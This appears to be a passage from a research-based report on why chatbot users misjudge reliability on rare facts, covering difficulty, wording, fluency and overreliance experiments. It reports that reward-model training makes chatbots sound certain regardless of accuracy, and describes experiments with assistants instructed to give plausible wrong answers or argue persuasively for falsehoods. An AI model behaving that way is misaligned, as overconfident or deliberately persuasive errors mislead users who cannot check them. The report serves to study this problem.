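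These results come from older models, and the evidence on later ones is incomplete. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same behaviour in models released later in 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show that the problem persisted, but they don't measure how common it was.

Newer work suggests that as models improve, a question's difficulty for people may become a weaker guide to its difficulty for a model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on about 4,000 mathematics competition problems. It used students' results to measure human difficulty, and estimated difficulty for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from the model's internal activity just before it answered. The correlation between the two was about 0.65 at the model's low reasoning setting and about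 0.45 at the high setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's success on problems that students find hard, which makes students' results less informative about the remaining failures. That is plausible, but their estimates of the model's difficulty also became less accurate at higher settings, which alone would lower the correlation.

How closely a model's failures match people's also depends on the type of model. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares people and models on code deliberately made hard to read. For small models trained to reason, the correlation between human and model accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.47. For models trained mainly to write code or follow instructions, it was close to zero. A user who switches chatbots might therefore have to learn the new one's weaknesses from scratch.

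Experts may be better at predicting which questions a model will fail. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments, and their accuracy followed human experts' difficulty ratings more closely than it followed the models' own stated confidence. But these experts already knew the field, so the result doesn't show that other users could do the same.

Failures also follow patterns that a program can find. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a predictor that uses ratings of what each question demands of a model. On tests that were new to it, the predictor distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.71 for its reasoning model o1. An ordinary user has neither the ratings nor a record of the model's past results.

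The idea of difficulty doesn't apply well to rare facts. The newer tests mostly involve working something out, but nobody can work out which station first showed *To Serve and Protect*. The question is easy for someone who watched the series on KVOS-TV in 1993 and remembers it, and nearly impossible for everyone else.

### The user can't see how rare a fact is

Even users who know that accuracy depends on how often a topic appears in the training text can rarely check how often it does, because most developers don't publish that text. Users can't tell from the wording of the question either, since a question about an obscure series looks just like one about a famous series.

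The wording of a question can also affect whether a model answers it correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested each of their questions in 15 natural phrasings. In their example, a user might find that a model gets "Add 3913 and 92" wrong but "3913 + 92 =" right. Models trained to follow instructions were more consistent than earlier ones, but the phrasing still changed some results at every level of difficulty. Users couldn't solve this by sticking to one good phrasing, because some phrasings that helped with hard questions led to more errors on easy ones.

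The language or spelling of a request can also make an error more likely, even when the user is asking for the same thing, and this would be hard for the user to guess. Badhe and colleagues report that models do consistently worse with messages in Indian languages when they are typed in the Roman alphabet, as many people do, than in the native script. This happens even when the model appears to have understood the request. Models also often fail at reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they solve reliably in standardised English.

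The same question can produce different answers. Chatbots often pick each word partly at random, favoring likelier words. If a model's training gives KVOS-TV only a modest probability, the name may appear in one answer and not in the next. Badhe and colleagues point out that many systems also discard the least likely words before picking, so a rare but correct name may never appear. One right answer about an obscure subject is therefore rather weak evidence that the model will answer correctly when someone else asks.

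### How an average hides rare questions

People notice how often a tool fails. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the failures had been on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference. Because these are average bids, participants may still have learned which diagrams the tool got wrong, but their overall willingness to use it depended mainly on how often it had failed.

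An overall failure rate is misleading when the failures are concentrated in a few questions. Suppose that 5% of a user's questions are rare, and that a model is right on 97% of the common questions and 45% of the rare ones. Out of 2,000 questions, it gets 1,843 of the 1,900 common ones and 45 of the 100 rare ones right, or 94.4% overall. A user who knows this figure exactly and applies it to a rare question overestimates the model's chance of being right by 49 points. The rare questions also account for 55 of the 112 errors, or nearly half.

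A system can have a good average because it does well on the large groups in a test, while failing on a small group that nobody has counted separately. Researchers call this *hidden stratification*. Patients with rare diseases are the kind of group that an average can hide. Badhe and colleagues report that language models do well on common conditions, but that open models in one study failed to predict about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even when the researchers had included the relevant signs in the question. Because rare diseases are a small share of cases, even a 60% failure rate would barely lower an average over all patients.

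Users are likely to overestimate even the model's average accuracy, because they ask about what they don't know and so don't notice some of its errors. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), an interview study of ChatGPT users, most participants thought they could generally tell whether an answer was accurate, especially on subjects they knew. One relied on whether the answer was phrased in a "weird way", which would not help with a confidently worded error.

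Suppose the user in the example notices a third of the errors on common questions (19) and one in eleven of the errors on rare questions (5). The user now knows of 24 errors in 2,000 answers and would estimate the model's accuracy at 98.8%, which is almost 54 points too high for rare questions. Most of those 24 errors were on common questions, so the user has little reason to suspect that rare ones are a particular problem.

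The share of rare questions also differs from one user to another. The following table applies the same imagined model, with the same accuracy on common and rare questions, to users who ask different things:

| Share of the user's questions that are rare | Right answers overall | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.4% | 5.6 |
| 20% | 86.6% | 13.4 |
| 40% | 76.2% | 23.8 |
| 60% | 65.8% | 34.2 |

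The last user gets about six times as many wrong answers as the first. If a developer published the accuracy measured on the first user's questions, that figure would be almost 29 percentage points too high for the last user.

People who live in places that English-language websites rarely discuss are probably nearer the bottom of this table. They may ask about the same things as anyone else, such as food, festivals, schools and local history, but the training text contains less about these things where they live. Badhe and colleagues note that models' weakness on little-discussed history particularly affects communities whose records were digitized late or only in part. Models may also confuse the histories of separate indigenous peoples, or apply Western norms to local situations.

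The language of a question can also make a model more likely to fail. Developers usually split text into tokens in a way that suits English. A common English word may be a single token, while a word in a less documented language breaks into many fragments, which makes it harder to learn. Someone who asks in such a language about a local custom may therefore face two disadvantages, the language and the obscure topic. Reviews by English speakers, who mostly ask about well-documented places, would give that person little warning.

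### Could users learn that obscure means unreliable?

Users could still be careful whenever a subject seems obscure, even without knowing exactly how often a fact appeared in the training text, and some already are. The participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* said that ChatGPT's errors often occurred with highly specific or technical topics.

The rule that models do worse on obscure topics has some basis. Popularity predicted accuracy on the older PopQA test, and Zhou and colleagues found the same with questions that asked for the largest city within a certain distance of another city. Models did better when the city in the question was well known. Of the measures they tried, that city's popularity also best matched how difficult people expected the question to be, so people's sense of obscurity was at least roughly right.

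It would be very useful for the user with 2,000 questions to know exactly which ones were about rare topics. The user could check only those 100 answers and catch 55 of the 112 errors. Rarity would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.73.

A less reliable sense of which questions are rare helps the user much less, because there are so many common questions to mistake for rare ones. Suppose the user recognises 60 of the 100 rare questions but also suspects one in ten of the common ones, which adds 190. The user would then check 250 answers and catch about 39 errors. Around 85% of the checked answers would be right, and a user who kept finding nothing wrong might well stop checking.

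Users are likely to misjudge which questions will fail, because a subject can be familiar to them and rare in the training text. Somebody who grew up in Vancouver in the 1990s, for example, may think of *To Serve and Protect* as a well-known programme. Conversely, a subject that is new to the user may have thousands of web pages about it. Famous subjects also have obscure facts attached to them, and Mozafari and colleagues found that popularity is a poor guide to which rare subjects are the rarest.

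Users who suspect that a model will fail on a question may still accept its answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge models' answers, the participants could recognise difficult questions but still often accepted wrong answers to them. They did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, even though the models made more errors.

Practice could help, at least under good conditions. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants chose 60 times whether an AI or a person should solve a mathematics problem, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. A colour showed which of two types the problem belonged to. People solved 78% of one type and 23% of the other, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the second type. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants settled on this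 policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When it was presented as a plain "black box", 73% settled on the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the figures are rough. Still, a large minority failed to learn a simple rule despite immediate feedback and coloured labels. A chatbot user gets no label on a rare question and often never finds out whether the answer was right.

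Even a user who applied the rule perfectly would know only that an answer about a rare subject had a 45% chance of being right. Discarding all 100 such answers would avoid 55 errors but also lose 45 correct answers, and nothing about the subject shows which answers are correct.

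## What do users take as signs that an answer is reliable?

Users who can't judge an answer's content can still look at how it is written. In conversation, the way a person answers is some evidence of what they know. Someone who has never heard of *To Serve and Protect* will usually hesitate or say very little when asked which station first showed it. But a language model can write a smooth, friendly and detailed paragraph about the series whether or not it has stored the station's name.

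Researchers have found that longer explanations, fluent language, a conversational tone and confident wording can all make an answer more believable, but they are poor guides to whether it is right.

### Longer explanations

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities it gives to the words, but users see only the words. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Steyvers and colleagues studied how well users can judge that confidence from the text. They showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

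The researchers compared people's confidence in the model's answers with the model's own confidence. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the two. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. When people read the model's ordinary explanations, they overestimated its accuracy, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's did.

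Relabelling can close only the calibration gap. A user who is always 30 points too confident could subtract 30 points from every estimate but would still rank the answers in the same order.

Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. This could be a particular problem with rare facts, because much of a long answer may be correct even when the rare fact is wrong. A model could accurately describe the Vancouver police, the format of the series and Canadian television in the 1990s, and then name the wrong station. A reader who recognised some of the correct details might reasonably take them as evidence that the station was correct too.

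The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may have better-calibrated internal confidence, but that would help users only if it changed the text they read. When Steyvers and colleagues adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed.

### Fluent and friendly answers

In a study by communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

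People may have noticed the errors even though they rated the two systems equally. If they had noticed nothing and simply liked fluent language, they should have rated the eloquent system higher. The university's interpretation is that fluency made the false answers as credible as the curt, correct ones, which suggests that the errors reduced the system's credibility and fluency made up for the loss. Fluency might matter more for an obscure television series than for a familiar subject, because few people could recognise a false statement about the series.

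A conversational tone can also make false information more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), from Pennsylvania State University, describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a sample prompt, and the assistant replied with false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the replies were more conversational.

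Liao and Sundar connect this result to a common belief that machines lack human intuition and subjective judgment. The more conversational the chatbot was, the less this belief made users think less of it. Sundar also points out that a chatbot's reply seems tailored to the user because it responds to their specific question.

Because every participant received false information, the experiment shows that a conversational tone can increase belief in errors, but not that it makes people worse at telling errors from correct answers. The same tone might increase belief in correct answers just as much, which would be an improvement for users who tend to doubt chatbots too much. However, a chatbot can use this tone for both correct and incorrect answers.

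The experiment also tested whether a verification tool could make people more skeptical. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the reply before they could continue. A third group had the same button but could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had no way to verify the reply. The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among participants who clicked the button. Those who verified the information were also less likely to accept the false claims.

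When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked. They may already have been more doubtful than the others, so comparing the two groups could make the tool look more effective than it was. The group that had to click is a better test because its members did not choose whether to verify. But a tool that checks claims about ginger and cancer has plenty of medical evidence to draw on. It might find nothing about which station first showed an obscure series, and users would have to decide how to interpret the lack of evidence.

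Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that politeness made people less susceptible to a chatbot's false answers in an experiment with a difficult quiz. This doesn't directly contradict Liao and Sundar's result, because a reply can be polite without being chatty. It suggests that a chatbot can be courteous without misleading people more.

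### Confident wording and plain statements

A model can also state how confident it is, by writing "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure, maybe" before an answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied how people respond to such phrases. They asked 25 people in the United States to imagine a trivia game in which an AI agent helped them. Each person saw 106 questions about the capitals of countries such as Palau, which the researchers chose because few participants would know the answers. The participants saw only the beginning of the agent's reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer later.

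People relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when its reply began either confidently or with a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When the reply began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They therefore treated a plain statement as a confident one, even though it didn't indicate how sure the model was.

This matters because chatbots of the time usually answered in plain statements. Between June and November 2023, the researchers put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. When the models weren't asked to explain their answers or express certainty, only about 5% of their answers contained any phrase about how sure they were.

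When the researchers asked the models to use phrases expressing confidence or doubt, the models used them much more often, but the phrases were only a weak guide to accuracy. Confidently worded answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On average, 20% of answers contained confident wording and 14% contained hedges. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.6 for telling right answers from wrong ones by their wording, where 0.5 is chance.

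People can use an answer's wording to decide well whether to rely on it, if the wording matches the answer's accuracy. In a further experiment, participants played 50 rounds and learned after each choice whether Marvin had been right. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and earned nothing for looking up the answer. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. In one version of the game, every right answer was confidently worded and every wrong one was hedged. Participants in this version made the best choice 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and almost none of the hedged ones.

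In another version, Marvin gave five confidently worded wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and participants relied on 73% of them. In the remaining 30 rounds, the wording matched accuracy, but participants made the best choice only 86% of the time. A group that instead saw five hedged right answers made the best choice 98% of the time once the wording became reliable. The confident errors also made people slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers, although all the hedged answers in that version were wrong.

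Each version had only 25 participants, and the scores are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove people who weren't taking the task seriously. Still, a few confident errors seem to have made the wording less useful to people even after it had become completely reliable.

### Why chatbots rarely sound unsure

A chatbot's confident style partly reflects what people prefer to read. Developers commonly ask people to choose the better of two answers. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more hedges than confident phrases before this training, and the reverse after it.

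They also tested a publicly available reward model on questions about capital cities, changing only the phrase that introduced the answer. Plain statements received an average score of 4.03, confidently worded ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A chatbot trained to maximize this reward model's scores would learn to state its answers plainly and, above all, to avoid hedging.

The evidence that human raters caused this preference is weaker. In the data used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. That difference is small, and raters may have rejected some hedged answers for other faults. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so raters did not favour them. Raters seem to have mildly disliked hedges, and the reward model amplified this into a heavy penalty.

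This gives models a second reason to sound sure, besides the tests that reward guessing. Tests influence whether a model answers at all, while human feedback influences how it words the answer. A model could therefore learn to abstain more often and still sound equally certain about every answer it gives.

### Wording in other languages

The meaning of a hedge depends partly on how often people use it. A phrase such as "I think" may signal doubt in one language and be an ordinary way of speaking in another. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested this with three models from 2024 (OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1). They gave the models 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in each of five languages and asked them to include a phrase about their certainty. The instructions included equal numbers of confident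 and uncertain phrases as examples.

Native or advanced speakers then rated how strong GPT-4o's phrases were. The researchers trained a program on these ratings to classify the Llama models' phrases. The raters agreed with each other only moderately at best, so the distinction between confident and moderately confident wording is imprecise.

GPT-4o broadly followed each language's habits for expressing certainty. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were hedges. In Mandarin, 80% were confident, compared with 42% in English. But its confidently worded answers were wrong more often in every other language than in English. In Mandarin, 18% of them were wrong, compared with 11% in English.

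To see how people responded, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Every participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, with only the beginning of the model's reply. As in the earlier study, they could rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They relied on confident wording 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. (The lower English figure than in the earlier experiment may reflect different participants and questions, so neither is a fixed rate at which people believe confident answers.)

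The participants who spoke Japanese also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than on hedged answers in English, probably because hedges are so common in Japanese that people notice them less. This reduced the benefit of the model's more frequent hedging in Japanese. A developer who counted hedges could therefore conclude that a model was safer in Japanese, even though its users were more likely to act on its uncertain answers.

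### How often confident wording would mislead

Confident wording does harm only if the answer is wrong and the user relies on it. Rathi and colleagues combine the two in a measure they call *overreliance risk*:

$$\text{overreliance risk} = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{confident wording}) \times P(\text{rely} \mid \text{confident wording})$$

In English, 11.26% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers are wrong, and people rely on its confidently worded answers 66.34% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives about 7.5%, so out of 100 confidently worded answers, a user would rely on seven or eight that are wrong.

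The table shows the calculation for the most and least accurate of the three models. It also gives the share of all answers that each model got wrong, calculated from its accuracy, to show how much a user can infer from the confident wording.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| *GPT-4o* | | | | |
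| Wrong among all answers | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| Wrong among confidently worded answers | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Overreliance risk | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| *Llama-3.1-8B* | | | | |
| Wrong among all answers | 41% | 63% | 77% | 69% |
| Wrong among confidently worded answers | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Overreliance risk | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

Averaged over the four languages, the risk was just over 9% for GPT-4o and about 40% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o's confident wording was somewhat informative, because those answers were wrong less often than its answers in general. Confident wording from Llama-3.1-8B was almost useless as a sign of reliability. In German, 77% of its answers were wrong whether or not they sounded certain.

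These percentages are shares of confidently worded answers only. GPT-4o used confident wording in 42% of its English answers, so the 7.5% risk comes to about three misleading answers in every 100 overall. That figure leaves out wrong answers with moderate or hedged wording, some of which people would also rely on. It also leaves out plain statements with no mention of certainty, because the researchers had told the models to express their certainty. In ordinary use, plain statements may well mislead more people than explicit claims of certainty do.

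Multiplying the two rates also assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether they are right or wrong. The experiment could not test this, because participants saw how a reply began but not the answer. The error rates came from different questions. On familiar subjects, users would notice some errors, so the true risk would be lower than calculated. The assumption is more realistic for rare facts, where a wrong answer usually looks as plausible as a right one.

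None of these studies sorted its questions by how often the facts appear in training text. The geography questions come closest to testing rare facts, because participants were unlikely to know the capital of Palau or Kiribati. But many lists and encyclopedias give the capitals of small countries, so these facts may be common in training text even though most people don't know them. The experiments therefore put participants in the position of a user who can't check an answer from memory, but they don't show how often a model words its answers confidently when it lacks the fact.

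Suppose a model is right on 97% of common questions and 45% of rare ones, but words every answer with the same confidence. If users rely on confidently worded answers 66% of the time, the risk of relying on a wrong answer is about 2% for common questions and 36% for rare ones. The difference comes entirely from the model's error rate, since users behave the same way in both cases.

The error rates of 2023 and 2024 models are now out of date, but people's responses to wording may have changed less. In November 2026, about 24% of Claude Fable 5.1's definite answers were wrong on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of expert knowledge, compared with 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. If both models worded those answers confidently and people still relied on them 66% of the time, people would rely on a wrong answer about 16% of the time with Claude Fable 5.1 and 5% of the time with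 Gemini 4 Carbon.

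## How often do people follow a wrong answer, and do they learn from being misled?

In experiments, people who ask a chatbot a question and get a wrong answer usually accept it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is often wrong. In the original test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with access to an AI assistant could choose whether to consult it, and hidden instructions made it right on some problems and wrong on others.

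Participants consulted the assistant on more than half of the problems. According to the news site Futurism, one of the three experiments had 359 participants, who, when they consulted the assistant, followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. They rejected wrong advice nearly three times as often as correct advice, but still followed most of it.

Some of the people who followed wrong advice would have made a mistake anyway, so the 79.8% figure overstates the harm. In their first experiment, Shaw and Nave found that accuracy was 15 percentage points lower with a wrong assistant than with no assistant, and 25 points higher with a correct one. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. Accuracy still depended on whether the assistant was right when people were under time pressure, and when they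 received both payment and feedback on each problem. People who trusted AI more, or who were less inclined to effortful thinking, were more likely to follow the assistant.

A participant who doubted the assistant could work these problems out with a pencil. That option doesn't exist for most rare facts.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used questions much closer to tail knowledge. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films that few people write about, such as the colour of the turtle in Enzo d'Alò's animated film *Momo*. The assistant, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

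In the first experiment, people without the assistant declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also measured how many answers were right. In these, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
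|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Advice on request, with confidence ratings* | | | | |
| No payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| *Advice on request, with reminders of the payment* | | | | |
| No payment for accuracy | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| *Advice shown automatically* | | | | |
| No payment for accuracy | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
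| Payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The number of right answers fell by about two-thirds when there was no payment, so some participants must have given up right answers that they already had or would have reached on their own. If people had asked the assistant only when they had no idea, its errors would have replaced blanks and left the number of right answers unchanged.

People with the assistant were also much surer of their answers. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average without payment was 30 out of 100 for people working alone and 76 for those with the assistant. With payment, the averages were 38 and 74.

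Paying people for accuracy made them somewhat more careful. In the two experiments where they had to ask for advice, they asked about 5.4 and 5.3 times out of six without payment, and 4.9 and 4.5 times with it. People with the assistant also got more questions right when they were paid for accuracy, probably because they ignored its advice more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people decline more often and that the assistant would weaken this effect, but they found no sign of weakening. Payment had at most a small effect on declining, while the assistant had a large effect with or without payment.

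In the experiment with reminders, people who worked alone for payment got 27% right and about 32% wrong, which comes to a loss of roughly three cents over six questions. People with the assistant got 16% right and about 76% wrong, a loss of about 36 cents that they could have avoided by leaving every question blank.

The researchers chose questions that the assistant would get wrong, so the accuracy figures don't measure how accurate AI assistants are in general. When they tried three newer models in July 2026, the models were often right on five of the six questions. All three failed on the sixth, which asks what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The correct answer is a Toyota Aygo, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered that she rides a scooter, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash that she has no car of her own, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 that she drives a Toyota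 Auris. Most people ask only one model, so they would not have seen that the three disagreed.

### When a reliable assistant starts to fail

Most users ask a rare question after the chatbot has correctly answered many common ones. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) created a similar situation in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. They gave 917 people in the United States and Britain nine questions each about online videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the *Titan* submersible. One group had only the videos, while the others could also question an assistant that had processed them. For some of the people with the assistant, the researchers secretly changed its instructions before the last three questions, so that it gave plausible but wrong answers more than 90% of the time.

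The researchers recorded whether each participant had watched most of the video segment that contained the answer. The table shows the share of right answers for the longer videos, which lasted one to five minutes. Most of its figures come from adding or subtracting the differences the researchers report.

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% | 50% |
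| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Assistant giving wrong answers | 81% | 17% |

When the assistant was helpful, people who skipped the video did almost as well as those who watched it. After the change, those who skipped it got far fewer answers right than people who skipped it and had no assistant. About 60% of the answers in that last round came from people who had not watched the relevant part, so only about 43% of all the answers were right. Participants chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful or suspicious to begin with, so the table doesn't show exactly how much watching would have helped the others.

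A few people seem to have noticed that something was wrong. The share who asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part rose from 8% to 16% for videos under a minute, and from 10% to 14% for longer ones. People with short videos also lost the time savings that others had gotten from the assistant. But average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5, whether people had a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none.

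People had also come to use the assistant more and the videos less between the first round and the last. That was sensible while the assistant was right, but it meant that more of them depended on it when it began to fail. Because nobody told them which answers were wrong, they had little chance to adjust.

### Learning from a bad record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to distrust an assistant that keeps misleading them. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, which were hard enough that people did no better than chance. Participants then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. Depending on the group, the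 chatbot argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and in the second they didn't. In both, the fifth question was one they had been very unsure about. In the third experiment, a random subset of participants learned the right answers. The test was also harder for the chatbot, because each participant's fifth question was one they had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. The chatbot therefore always argued for a wrong answer on that question. The table gives the share of participants who ended up agreeing with the chatbot on the fifth question.

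| | Chatbot right on the first four | Right on two | Wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Participant unsure* | | | |
| Learned the right answers (123 people) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Did not (128 people) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| *Participant confident and correct* | | | |
| Learned the right answers (106 people) | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Did not (97 people) | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People who learned the right answers adjusted to the chatbot's record within four questions. People who didn't learn them were as likely to follow a chatbot that had been wrong every time as one that had been right every time. (In the last row, the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance.)

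Even participants who knew of all four errors often switched to the adviser's answer when they were unsure. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of unsure participants would have switched by chance, so the 61% switch rate is less extreme than it looks. Switching is still hard to justify, because when a question has only two answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right: you can pick the other answer. A participant might reasonably have blamed the four errors on bad luck, since an adviser who tossed a coin would make them one time in 16, but that would be no reason to follow the adviser on the fifth question.

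These participants did realise that the chatbot was unreliable, and their trust in it had fallen further than their reliance on it. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the chatbot that had been right.

A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and found that people trusted the AI more from the start. In the first conversation in which the adviser disagreed with them, 83% adopted the AI's answer, compared with 50% for a human adviser's. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. When the AI had been right on all four earlier questions, 90% followed it on the fifth, not much more than the initial 83%. When it had been right on only two, 55% did. People seem to begin with high trust in a chatbot and lower it when they learn of errors,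 so a user who never learns of any will keep trusting it as much.

### Noticing an error without drawing a conclusion

People could sometimes tell that the chatbot was wrong without any feedback. They had strong opinions on the first four questions, and in the third experiment, when the chatbot contradicted them, they agreed with it 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet on the fifth question, people who had resisted several false claims were no more sceptical than people who had heard only true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

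This ability to resist false claims also depended on confidence. Across all four experiments, a participant who was 90% confident was about 17 points more likely to accept a true claim than a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. Someone who asks about a rare fact is usually closer to 50% confident, or has no opinion at all. Confidence is also an imperfect defence, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to mislead about it. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to mislead, which fits what Shaw and Nave found.

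Learning therefore depends heavily on someone else supplying the right answer. A pub quiz is unusual because the quizmaster reads out the answers at the end of the round. Jones and colleagues give several reasons why ordinary users seldom get such feedback. The results of dietary or financial advice may take years to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes, so the applicant can't easily trace it to the chatbot's advice. Questions about history may never get a definite answer.

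Users could learn that a model is unreliable on rare topics from very little feedback, if they received it. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that a model is right on 90% of rare questions or on only 45%. Each answer the user learns is wrong multiplies the odds of the lower figure by 5.5, and each one the user learns is right halves them. If the user learned the truth about five rare answers and three were wrong, the odds would favour the lower figure by about 40 to 1.

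But if the user learns the truth about only one in 20 answers on rare topics, it takes 100 such questions to learn the truth about five. If 5% of the user's questions are on rare topics, that means 2,000 questions in all, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. The user would also have to recognise that the five answers belong together. Someone who added them to everything else they knew about the chatbot would see three errors among many successes.

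### Planted errors and small payments

The error rates in these studies are artificial because experimenters need enough wrong answers to measure how people respond to them. A result such as 79.8% describes what people do after they have asked for advice and received a wrong answer. How often people are misled in daily life also depends on how often they ask and how often the model fails.

Errors that a chatbot makes on instruction may differ from ordinary ones. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot had instructions to persuade, and conversations with it changed far more minds than a one-line hint giving the same answer (42% versus 17% on the fifth question in the third experiment). A chatbot that is mistaken about a television station has no such instructions, and may give up its answer as soon as the user objects. But a model told to defend a falsehood sometimes does it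 badly. The chatbots abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations in which they had to argue for a wrong answer, and in almost none of the others. The film experiments avoid this problem because their wrong answers were real errors that Step 3.5 Flash had made when asked an ordinary question.

Participants also had little reason to check answers carefully. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for right answers. In the film experiments, a right answer earned at most ten cents, or about 22 seconds' pay at the $16.28 an hour that Møller and colleagues paid. People might check more when their health or money is at stake, but they might check less at home than in a study, where an unusual task and a request to "think critically" could make them more cautious. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people who rejected the assistant's advice had checked other sources, so the effect of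 payment on checking remains unknown.

The studies were also short. Participants' experience with the chatbot was limited to four conversations in one study and six questions in another, while a regular user may have months of mostly good experience. None of the experiments let people ask about something they needed to know for themselves.

### When following a doubtful answer makes sense

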